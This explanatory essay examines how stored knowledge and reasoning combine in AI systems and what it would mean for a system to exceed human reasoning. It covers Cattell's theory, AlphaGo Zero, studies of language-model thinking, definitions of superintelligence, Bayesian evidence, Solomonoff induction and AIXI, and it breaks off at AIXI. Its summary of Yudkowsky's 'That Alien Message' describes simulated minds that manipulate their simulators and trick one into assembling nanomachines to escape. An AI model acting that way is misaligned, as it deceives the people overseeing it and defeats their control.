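# Knowledge, reasoning and superintelligence: what it would mean for an AI system to exceed human reasoning across domains

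## Knowledge and reasoning in people and machines

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, not just a few such as chess or Go. People disagree widely about what such a system could do, and much of the disagreement is about how it would use stored knowledge and reasoning to get its answers. Stored knowledge is information a system can use without having to work it out, whether it is in a document, a database or the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts). Reasoning is deriving something not already stored, through several steps of inference or search. People who think that enough reasoning can make up for missing knowledge will expect a superintelligence to achieve a lot by reasoning alone, while those who doubt it will expect the same system to need laboratories, field trials and a lot of time.

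Most adults know from memory that 7 × 8 is 56. Hardly anyone knows 47 × 83, but a person can work it out by adding 47 × 80, which is 3,760, to 47 × 3, which is 141, to get 3,901. This is reasoning, though it relies on memorized multiplication tables. Proving a new theorem takes much more reasoning because no remembered result settles the question, but a mathematician still uses known definitions and theorems throughout. Whether an answer comes from knowledge or reasoning depends on how a particular solver reaches it, so the same problem can require recall from one person and reasoning from another. A student who has read Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes can recite it, while one who hasn't must find a proof.

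### Cattell's two kinds of ability

In 1943, the psychologist Raymond Cattell split adult mental capacity into "fluid" and "crystallized" ability. Brown (2016) quotes the original definitions in *Hebb and Cattell*, a history of the theory. Fluid ability is a general power to "discriminate and perceive relations between any fundaments, new or old", where a fundament is one of the items being related. Cattell held that it grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of long-established habits of judgement in a particular field. Fluid ability originally built these habits, but they no longer need fresh insight to operate.

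Part of the idea came from Donald Hebb, a psychologist who tested patients in Montreal in the late 1930s after surgeons had removed part of a frontal or temporal lobe to treat their epilepsy. One man without his right temporal lobe scored 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on language tests but below the mean on mazes and block puzzles. Hebb came to think that a person may need intellectual power to find a good response the first time, but not necessarily to keep producing it. Brown, who read the letters between Hebb and Cattell, concludes that Cattell adopted Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B" and renamed them.

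*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the modern version of the theory, in which fluid reasoning is one of several related abilities, alongside working memory and processing speed. Fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier in life, while crystallised knowledge peaks later and holds up for longer. Cattell's "investment hypothesis" is that people build crystallised knowledge by using their fluid ability to learn. Both are hard to measure. Cattell thought that intelligence tests measure a mixture of the two at every age, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns against treating a single test of visual patterns, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, as a measure of all fluid reasoning.

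### Definitions for AI systems

It is often possible to switch off a computer program's thinking and see what performance remains, which nobody can do with a person. In March 2025, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt used this to give the old terms a more exact meaning for AI, in four definitions.

- Stored knowledge (Cotton-Barratt writes "crystallized knowledge") is the data that carries information relevant to the task. In some AI systems the trained network is all there is. A database that the system can consult counts too, much as a book does for a human reader.
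- Capacity for thought is the computing power a system can spend on a problem, together with the procedure that decides how to spend it.
- Crystallised intelligence is how well the system performs with almost no thinking, for instance on a single pass through its network.
- Fluid intelligence is the improvement over that baseline when the system uses its full capacity for thought.

The definitions fit into two lines. Let P(K, c) be performance on some task, given stored knowledge K and an amount of thinking c. Let ε be a very small amount of thinking and C the full capacity. Then:

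crystallised intelligence = P(K, ε)

fluid intelligence = P(K, C) − P(K, ε)

The two add up to total performance. The baseline uses ε instead of zero because a network that computes nothing gives no answer. The letter c combines the thinking procedure and the computing power, even though a bad procedure can waste any amount of hardware.

Unlike Cattell's fluid ability, which belongs to the person, Cotton-Barratt's fluid intelligence is the difference between two scores, so it depends on the test. A system that has stored every answer gets full marks at ε and therefore has no fluid intelligence on that test, however well it might reason about something else.

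### AlphaGo Zero with its search off and on

The clearest example is still AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes two parts of the program that correspond closely to K and c.

The stored knowledge is a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The thinking is a tree search that starts from the current position and follows a line of play. The search prefers moves that have turned out well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When the search reaches a position it has not yet examined, the network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update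 the average value of every move along the line. In training, the program ran 1,600 of these simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. In serious play, it chooses the move that the search has visited most.

The researchers switched the search off by having the program play the move to which the network gave the highest probability. They rated both versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network alone scored 3,055, while AlphaGo Zero with search, at five seconds a move, scored 5,185. In the notation above, P(K, ε) is 3,055 and the gain from thinking is 2,130 points. A gap that size would imply odds of more than 100,000 to one, although the scale isn't reliable for gaps that large.

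The network played well even without search. For comparison, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was rated 3,144 with search running on 176 graphics processors. The newer network needed very little computation to find good moves, because it had been trained to predict what the search would choose. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe how the improved network is put back into the search, which produces better games for the next network to learn from. This is a small instance of the cycle in which reasoning creates knowledge, so even the "no thinking" score depends heavily on earlier thinking.

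### How a language model comes to know and to reason

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. Software breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model has to predict each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. No one enters facts directly, but the model can't reliably continue "The capital of Australia is" unless its weights carry the answer in some form. Training leads it to learn about grammar, chemistry and the plots of novels in the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it pretrained its two models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. Models learn mostly what people have written down, so they miss much tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but often can't put into words.

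A model's reasoning comes largely from writing before it answers. The model generates each token with one pass through the network, and a pass can do only a limited amount of computation. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model many more passes before it answers, and each later step can use the earlier ones, just as a person multiplying 47 by 83 on paper can look back at 3,760, the product of 47 and 80.

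Pretraining alone gives a model some ability to do this, and reinforcement learning improves it. The model tries many problems, a scoring system marks the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The method works best on problems whose answers a computer can check with little computation, such as writing programs that must pass tests. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other areas, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of these specialists at once.

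The last ingredient is how much computation the model may spend on each question. In DeepSeek's tests of knowledge and reasoning, the same model had room for about 8,000 tokens in its non-thinking mode, 128,000 in the next mode and 384,000 in the highest. Users of Apertus 1.5, an open model, can turn thinking on or off for each request, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports tests of every version with thinking on and off. The weights stay the same while c changes, so this is close to AlphaGo Zero's switch.

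DeepSeek's release also comes close to the opposite experiment. Its smaller model has 284 billion weights and its larger one 1.6 trillion. The smaller model does worse on knowledge tests, but with a larger thinking budget it gets comparable results on reasoning tasks. It still trails on the hardest tasks that require many actions in a row. These results suggest that extra thinking makes up for a smaller network more readily on a mathematics problem than on a question about an obscure fact, although the comparison doesn't change K alone, because size affects more than memory.

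### Why the two do not come apart

How much an hour of thinking improves a system's performance depends on what the system already knows. Suppose two equally quick mathematicians spend a week on the same problem. One knows a theorem that settles the hard case in one line, and the other has to rediscover it or find another route. The first gets further in the week, and the difference looks like better reasoning. Performance therefore can't be written as a sum of separate contributions from knowledge and thinking, P(K, c) = f(K) + g(c), because the gain from more thinking, P(K, C) − P(K, ε), depends on K.

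In AlphaGo Zero, the value of search also depended on the quality of the network. At the start of training, the network had random weights and the program played at random, even with search. Once the network was good, the same kind of search added 2,130 Elo points. Silver and colleagues also compared different networks using the same search, at five seconds a move. Replacing the older AlphaGo network design with the new one improved play by roughly 1,200 Elo points, partly because the new design used computing time more efficiently.

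Knowledge can also shrink the gain from thinking, since a system that already has the answer has nothing left to work out. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, took measurements very close to the two formulas above. They asked 15 open language models the same multiple-choice questions twice, once for an immediate answer and once with step-by-step working. They counted accuracy on the immediate answers as knowledge, and the change in accuracy with working as the gain from reasoning. On the broad exam set MMLU, the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA gained 5.4 percentage points from thinking and the 70-billion version only 1.3. Thinking corrected about the same share of first mistakes in both, 40% and 38%, but the larger model had made far fewer, so its smaller gain does not mean that it reasons worse.

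The gains also varied by subject. Averaged over the models, thinking added 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered scores by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science. Yang and colleagues explain that a model which gets a history question wrong usually lacks the fact. Thinking can't supply the fact, and can lead the model to replace a correct first answer with a wrong one. This explanation seems sound, but the negative numbers may not hold for current systems, because these models were fairly small by the standards of 2026 and the smallest benefited least from thinking.

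A model may have a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it when asked. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, two of them from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, on simple factual questions with thinking switched on and off. The questions mostly needed no chain of logic, yet thinking brought out correct answers that up to 100 attempts without it had failed to find. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, one Gemini model gave a wrong name without thinking. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. Some of the benefit did not depend on what the model wrote. When the researchers replaced its working with "Let me think." repeated many times, accuracy on one question set still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Recalling related facts helped more but carried some risk. On the same set, 41.4% of answers were right when all the recalled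 facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false.

So P(K, ε) understates what a model knows, and part of the "fluid" gain is just better access to memory. From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a model inferred an answer or recalled it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives the example of a model that names the venue of the band Oasis's first show only after thinking. It might have inferred the venue from what it knew about Manchester clubs, or those details might have helped it recall a fact it had already stored. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to separate, since *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that such training can teach a model to recall its stored facts better. The baseline is also hard to measure in practice, because *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models go on reasoning in their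 visible output after being told not to.

Researchers can partly separate memory from reasoning by looking inside the network. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited a 7-billion-weight model to remove the components of its weights that matter least across text in general, which are also the ones it uses most to recite passages word for word. Recitation fell to between 3% and 16% of its former level, while logical reasoning kept 95% to 106% and recall of facts without a source text kept 74% to 86%. On these results, the edit seems to separate memory from reasoning rather well.

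Arithmetic does not fit this pattern. Scores on mathematics fell to between 66% and 74%, lower than for facts. In one word problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model set out exactly the same steps as before but added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether a model of that size had memorised its sums or needs very specialised weights to calculate exactly.

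## What counts as exceeding human reasoning

Calling a system superintelligent compares it with people, whereas switching its thinking on and off compares it with itself. The comparison with people depends on the tasks, on who attempts them, and on how much time and what tools those people have. A pocket calculator is better at long division than any living mathematician. A chess program beats the world champion, though not necessarily a world champion who can consult another chess program. Most definitions of superintelligence specify the tasks, are vaguer about the people, and leave out time and tools.

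### Definitions in words

The best-known early definition comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) called a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. The definition covers all intellectual tasks, but it compares the machine with individuals, so a machine could meet it and still be outperformed by a well-run laboratory. Good's conclusion about designing better machines also requires much less than his definition, since a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would be enough.

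Good thought the machine would need more than reasoning. In the same paper, he argued that it would need some physical form of both meaning and memory, and he modified a theory of Donald Hebb's to explain how the brain represents them physically.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a 1998 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than "the best human brains" in "practically every field, including scientific creativity ...". This presumably means outperforming the best physicist in physics and the best negotiator in negotiation, and no human comes close to matching the best people in every field. Because the definition includes wisdom and social skills, meeting it also depends partly on tacit knowledge.

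In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The institute described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together, and the second would be far harder to achieve.

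### Wording in law and government

Two bills in the US Congress, neither of which has passed, would ban artificial superintelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the ban would cover AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, and AI that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. The second category doesn't require breadth, so it would include a system that could design a deadly enough pathogen even if it did badly at everything else.

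President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, reports and websites. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in the U.S. Code, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spam filter seems to qualify, although the new name does not make it more capable.

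The US government's adoption of the term "super intelligence" has no bearing on whether any AI system exceeds human reasoning. The White House argues that the new name conveys the true capabilities of today's technology, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, but the order includes no test that a system could pass or fail. It gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, though Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that only Congress could enact one. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

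### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms that superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the chapter on these forms, summarises them as follows.

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and improves when it gains members or organises them better.
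- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

Working faster and adding more people help with different tasks. Someone who thinks and acts ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately will find it only a little sooner than one person would. A group does best when it can split the work into parts, though its members lose time talking to each other.

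Quality is harder to separate from speed. With enough time and paper, a person could in principle carry out any computer program by hand and reach the same answer, so without a time limit, no computer exceeds human reasoning. But if a network needs a trillion multiplications to produce one token, a person doing one multiplication a second would take about 32,000 years to produce that token. When people say that a task is beyond human reasoning, they mean that humans couldn't do it in any amount of time they could spend.

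Bostrom argues that each form could eventually produce the others, so they differ only in what they can do directly. A very fast mind could use its extra time to work out how to build a better mind. His argument is less convincing for the collective form. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* went through four lists of major advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed the way science is organised. Another, who had worked on graphene (sheets of carbon one atom thick), thought the problems had become harder, because each experiment in the field had to be much more complicated than the one before. A count of famous discoveries is a crude measure, and neither commenter could rule out the other's explanation. Still, 10,000 scientists don't achieve 10,000 times as much as one, so outperforming a large group may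 be less difficult than its size suggests.

### Averaging over every possible task

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter dealt with the choice of tasks by including all of them. In their measure of general intelligence, published in 2007, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

E is the set of all computable environments, which are worlds that a program could simulate and that give the agent rewards. Each environment μ works as a task. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ over its lifetime, on a scale from 0 to 1. ℓ(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−ℓ(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

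Suppose that two environments have equally short programs. In each, the agent presses one of two buttons 100 times. The left button gives a reward of 0.01 per press in the first environment, and the right button gives the same reward in the second. An agent with a fixed belief that left is correct collects 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, for an average of 0.5. Another agent starts out knowing less but can learn. It tries left once and switches if nothing happens, so it collects 1 and 0.99, for an average of 0.995.

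The Legg-Hutter score measures how well an agent learns rather than how much it already knows, because the agent enters every environment without any information about which one it is in, and facts about one world are worth little across all possible worlds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, argues that for language models, the score should therefore apply to the network design together with its training method, over a whole lifetime of learning. A trained model has already absorbed trillions of tokens, so it should be compared only with an ideal agent that has received the same data. Cotton-Barratt's two scores take K as given, while the Legg-Hutter score depends on how quickly an agent can build up K for itself.

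Nobody can compute the score, because no program can find ℓ(μ) for every environment. The formula also makes no reference to humans and sets no limit on how long the agent may compute between actions. No computer can run AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score. Genewein and colleagues therefore don't use the measure literally, but take from it the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, where AGI and superintelligence are regions that don't need exact boundaries.

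### Ten years of work with 2010 technology

Genewein and colleagues set a more definite bar for superintelligence than earlier definitions did. They define AGI as performing like the median person on most cognitive tasks, and expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of them already. On virtually all tasks, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. It must also do this in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts and a tenth of the time, that means outperforming 200,000 person-years of work in one year.

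Without the date, the standard would keep rising as better tools and textbooks made people more capable. In the extreme case, people could solve any problem by building a superintelligence and asking it, so no system could ever exceed them. A team that starts from 2010 technology could not do this within its ten years.

Fixing the date at 2010 lets the system use later discoveries that the experts cannot. The experts would have to work out from scratch a result that the system has stored from a 2015 paper, so the system could outperform them without reasoning any better. Problems that remain unsolved today would be a fairer test of reasoning, though the system would still have the benefit of newer methods.

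Nobody can assemble the 2010 team, so in practice AI systems have to be compared with what real research fields have achieved. They have begun to do well by that standard in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list, among other results, a proof that solutions of a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups. These achievements are superhuman by most standards, but they are in a single domain.

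They also consider a definition that needs no date. A system would be superintelligent if it did as well alone as with help from a large group of people. This could be a much higher bar, because people may be able to add something to a powerful AI's work for a long time. They decided against this definition partly because it suggests people would become unnecessary. Even if nobody could improve the system's thinking, somebody would still have to use it to produce things people want.

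Another approach is to write the tasks and the budget into the test itself. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) specifies a finite set of tasks, a scoring rule for each, and an account of the money, computing and human time spent. The total is a weighted geometric mean of scores for ten abilities, so high scores on some can't easily make up for a very low score on another. This test is much easier to run than a contest with hypothetical experts. But someone has to choose the tasks, and Chojecki still describes superintelligence as being better than humans at any task, which no finite set can establish.

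### Errors that nobody can predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning about superintelligence, compares an AI system with whoever is trying to second-guess it. As Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains, an agent is "efficient" relative to a person, within some domain, if that person can't systematically predict its mistakes.

Epistemic efficiency concerns estimates. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but nobody should be able to tell that its estimate is 10% too high. If a person could work that out, the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and correct itself. In symbols:

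E[x | x̂] = x̂

Here x is the true number, x̂ is the agent's estimate, and E is what the person expects after hearing the estimate. Short-term prices of heavily traded shares are an everyday comparison, because they are often wrong but hardly anyone can reliably say whether they are too high or too low.

Instrumental efficiency concerns actions. If the agent chooses action a, then for every alternative b that the person can think of,

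E[U(a)] ≥ E[U(b)]

where U measures how well the outcome satisfies the agent's own preferences. An ordinary player who sees a strong chess program make an odd move should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Companies fail this test despite employing thousands of people. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, because investors had seen the mistake for years and had no way to correct it.

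The definition specifies which humans the agent is compared with, but not how far ahead of them it is. A perfect noughts-and-crosses player, for example, is efficient relative to everyone on Earth. Efficiency depends on knowledge as well as reasoning. A guard who has just counted the people in a building can predict the error in a brilliant system's estimate of that number without being cleverer than the system. On Arbital's account, an efficient agent must therefore always be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any person's or institution's.

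One commenter on the page offers a short proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. The proof assumes that a superintelligence corrects any bias it knows of, and that it is better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. It could then predict any error that a person could, and would already have corrected it. The proof is valid, but the second assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and the guard is a counterexample to that assumption.

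Another commenter objects that neither the economic value of AI nor the problem of making it safe changes suddenly when a system becomes smarter than people in every way. On this view, efficiency would be enough for many interesting consequences, but almost none would require it. Someone replying on the page defends the concept as a quick answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will do something when a human can see a better option, but concedes that people often assume more efficiency than their arguments need. The objection seems right, because a system could cure diseases or break into banks even if people could still predict some of its mistakes.

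### What digital minds would have more of

These definitions don't explain how a system would come to exceed people. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power. The sorting in the right-hand column is not theirs.

| Advantage | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Better knowledge |
| Faster internal processing | More reasoning |
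| Larger memory | Better knowledge, and perhaps better reasoning |
| Freedom to move to another computer | More reasoning |
| Exact copying | More reasoning, by minds that are already trained |
| Sharing of experience | Better knowledge |

Gains in knowledge are already visible in language models, which can take in several books within seconds. Sharing knowledge between copies of a model could matter more. Much of what people learn is lost when they pass it on through speech and writing, whereas identical copies of a network can pool the weight adjustments that each has learned from its own experience. In principle, this could spread even know-how that nobody has put into words. Sharing has limits, though, because a record of what someone else did may not show what would have happened if they had acted differently.

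The extra reasoning comes from running faster and running many copies. According to *Superintelligence 5*'s summary of Bostrom's chapter, electronic components operate ten million times as fast as neurons, and their signals travel about two million times as fast. Thought wouldn't speed up by the same factor, because an artificial network may need far more operations than a brain for each step. Copying avoids the years of education that each new human expert needs. Once one copy has learned a speciality, its owner can run thousands more with the same memories and switch them off when the work is done.

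Very little in the table improves the reasoning itself. A larger working memory probably would, since a system that can hold a whole proof or program in memory will notice connections that a person misses. Bostrom adds that programmers can easily edit a digital mind without damaging the original, and can give it specialised parts for fields in which people rely on slow general reasoning. Human vision is specialised in this way and recognises a face without deliberate thought, and AlphaGo Zero's network did something similar for Go positions.

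Faster input might make reasoning worse. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence, whose argument Genewein and colleagues discuss, argues that people have to form compact abstractions and models of the world and of each other because they can take in and express very little compared with how much their brains process. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of raw data has less need for these abstractions and may never learn to form them. Models trained on human text seem to pick up human abstractions, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

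A system with all six advantages would certainly know more and think more than any person, but it would think better only if it could use the extra knowledge and thinking to reach better conclusions. AlphaGo Zero did this in Go, where the program could always check who had won.

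## The view that strong reasoning can make up for missing knowledge

AlphaGo Zero could become superhuman at Go by reasoning alone because it needed no information about its world beyond the rules of the game. A physicist has to learn how the world works from observations. In three essays in 2007 and 2008, Yudkowsky argued that people learn far less from their observations than they could, so a much better reasoner would need far fewer of them.

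### A message in the stars

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a thought experiment about an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star per second. The changes, read as ones and zeros, form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each, about 4.2 million bits in total. The changes then stop for ten years.

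Researchers notice that neighbouring cells resemble each other, more closely in one direction than in the other. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. One theory that passes this test is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The second grid fits this theory and shows that some of the objects are moving. The third requires a major revision of the laws of motion. By the fifth there are hardly any surprises, and people have worked out much of another universe's physics from a few frames of video.

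In the story, these people represent a superintelligence and the senders represent humanity. The senders are running our universe as a simulation, and three of their days last half a billion years for the people inside. The people learn the senders' psychology, talk their way onto the senders' internet, and trick someone into mixing vials whose contents assemble into tiny machines. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

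The people in the story use an enormous amount of thought in place of data, since a whole civilisation has ten years to study each frame. But before they build anything, they also read some of the senders' physics papers and learn from experiments the senders have already done. Their reasoning therefore greatly reduces their need for observations but doesn't remove it.

### Evidence counted in bits

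There is an exact way to measure how much evidence a reasoner needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if true) / P(observation if false)

An observation that is twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false doubles the odds of the hypothesis and counts as one bit of evidence. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities.

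Suppose there are 2^20 (about a million) hypotheses, all equally likely at the start. The odds on the true one are then about one to a million. Twenty independent observations that each favour it 2 to 1 multiply the odds by 2^20, which makes them about even. Two independent observations that each favour it 1,000 to 1 have nearly the same effect, because 1,000 × 1,000 is also about a million. Seven more 2-to-1 observations would then raise the probability from about 50% to above 99%.

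Most of the evidence is needed to find the right hypothesis, and little more is needed to be nearly certain of it. Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) uses this to defend Einstein's reply to a journalist who asked in 1919 what he would do if eclipse observations contradicted general relativity. Einstein said he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein must have had a great deal of evidence just to think of the right equations among so many possible ones, and that it would be a strange coincidence if this evidence were exactly enough to think of them but too little to trust them.

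A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains 7.4 million bits of data but fewer bits of evidence about the laws of physics, because many of the bits repeat each other and many others describe the colour of the apple. Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit with no correlation to a quantity carries no information about it. But he thinks these limits are far above anything people achieve.

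### Einstein in his armchair

*Einstein's Speed* (2008) gives the historical example. Einstein thought that a person in a closed room should be unable to tell how fast the room is moving, and this led to special relativity. He then extended the idea to acceleration. The mass that makes an object hard to push always equals the mass that gravity acts on, so gravity might be a form of inertia. The Earth would then be following the straightest available path through curved spacetime. Einstein spent years learning the mathematics of curved spaces, wrote down the simplest equations with the properties he wanted, and found that they explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

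Yudkowsky imagines another Earth on which physicists keep adding corrections to Newton's theory. They find Einstein's equations of general relativity only after measuring starlight bending near the Sun and clocks running faster in aeroplanes. Those physicists would insist that not even a perfect reasoner could have derived the equations from Mercury's orbit alone.

He explains that Einstein had learned from the other laws of physics what such laws tend to look like, which ruled out most possible laws of gravity in advance. In the notation used earlier, Einstein had a large K and added years of c. This supports a weaker claim than the alien story does, namely that a good reasoner needs few new observations in a field that already has many good ones. The history was also less straightforward than the essay suggests. In 1913, Einstein published an earlier version of the theory with the wrong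 equations, which gave a drift for Mercury of 18 arcseconds a century instead of about 43. The mismatch was one of his reasons for abandoning that version.

Einstein may also have been lucky. In a comment on *Einstein's Arrogance*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that most theorists believe they are right but are wrong, so Einstein could have been the one who happened to be right among many who reasoned the same way. Suppose there are 100 million possible theories and 20 bits of evidence, which narrow them to about a hundred. If a hundred theorists each pick one of those at random, on average one will pick the correct theory and be remembered for it.

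Yudkowsky replies in *Einstein's Speed* that Einstein succeeded repeatedly. If a hundred candidate theories remained each time, the chance of guessing right twice in a row would be one in 10,000. This is a good answer to the claim that Einstein was just lucky, but it is weaker if the evidence had left him with only three or four candidates. Yudkowsky also warns that the scientists remembered for discoveries tend to be those who made them first, on the least evidence, and that armchair reasoning has often failed. He advises people to collect all the evidence they can unless experiments are very costly or dangerous.

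### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out how a reasoner with unlimited computing power could learn from data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) traces his method to Epicurus, who taught that people should keep every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham, who taught that they should prefer simple ones. For a sequence of zeros and ones, the method has four steps.

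1. Treat every computer program that could print the sequence as a hypothesis.
2. Give each program a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. These are the same weights as in the Legg-Hutter score, and with a suitable way of writing programs they add up to at most 1.
3. Discard every program whose output contradicts the data so far.
4. Predict the next symbol by a vote of the remaining programs, each counted by its weight.

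Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs are left. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever, while the other is 15 bits long and prints 0101 followed by endless ones. The shorter program has 2^5 = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the method gives the next symbol a 32 in 33 chance of being 0. If a 1 appears instead, the shorter program is eliminated and only the longer one remains. When a process involves chance, the hypotheses assign probabilities to symbols, and a symbol that a hypothesis rated unlikely lowers its weight instead of eliminating it.

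This method can make only a limited number of mistakes if some program generates the sequence and the reasoner always guesses the symbol with more votes. Each wrong guess eliminates programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after ℓ wrong guesses at most 2^(−ℓ) is left. If the true program is ℓ bits long, it always keeps its weight of 2^(−ℓ), so it is then the only program left and the reasoner makes no further mistakes. A reasoner facing a 1,000-bit program therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a slightly looser limit of about 1.4ℓ, which follows from a theorem that also covers random processes.

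Solomonoff's own bound is for processes that involve chance. He published it 14 years after the theory itself, according to the history in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*:

Σ E[(M − μ)²] ≤ ℓ(μ) × ln 2 + a constant

At each step, μ is the probability that the true process assigns to the next symbol, and M is the probability that Solomonoff's method assigns to it. E averages over the sequences the process might produce, the sum runs over all steps, and ℓ(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the process. Since the total error is finite, the predictions must converge on the true probabilities, and the total error is smaller when the process is simple.

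According to Genewein and colleagues, Solomonoff induction has the lowest total prediction error on average over all computable worlds. In this formal sense, an ideal reasoner is as data-efficient as possible. The average weights those worlds as Solomonoff induction itself does, so a specialised method can still do better on a particular problem.

The bound limits how many mistakes the ideal reasoner makes, but not when it makes them. If a sequence has a million zeros followed by the digits of π, nothing in the zeros reveals what comes next, so even the ideal reasoner will fail to predict the change. The bound therefore shows that a simple world can't keep surprising the reasoner forever, but not that three frames of video are enough to learn a law of physics.

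The same mathematics also accounts for knowledge. Once the reasoner has seen some data, the bound on its future errors depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that generates the process when given those data as input. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the example of an endlessly repeated image with a complexity of a million bits. At first the bound allows hundreds of thousands of errors, but after the image has been shown once, it allows very few, because a short program can copy the image. This fits what Einstein did, since a reasoner that already has the relevant information needs very little more.

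### AIXI

Hutter turned this theory of prediction into a theory of action. His agent AIXI considers every program q that could be producing its observations and rewards, discards those that contradict its experience so far, and scores each possible plan:

value of plan = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × total future reward of the plan in q

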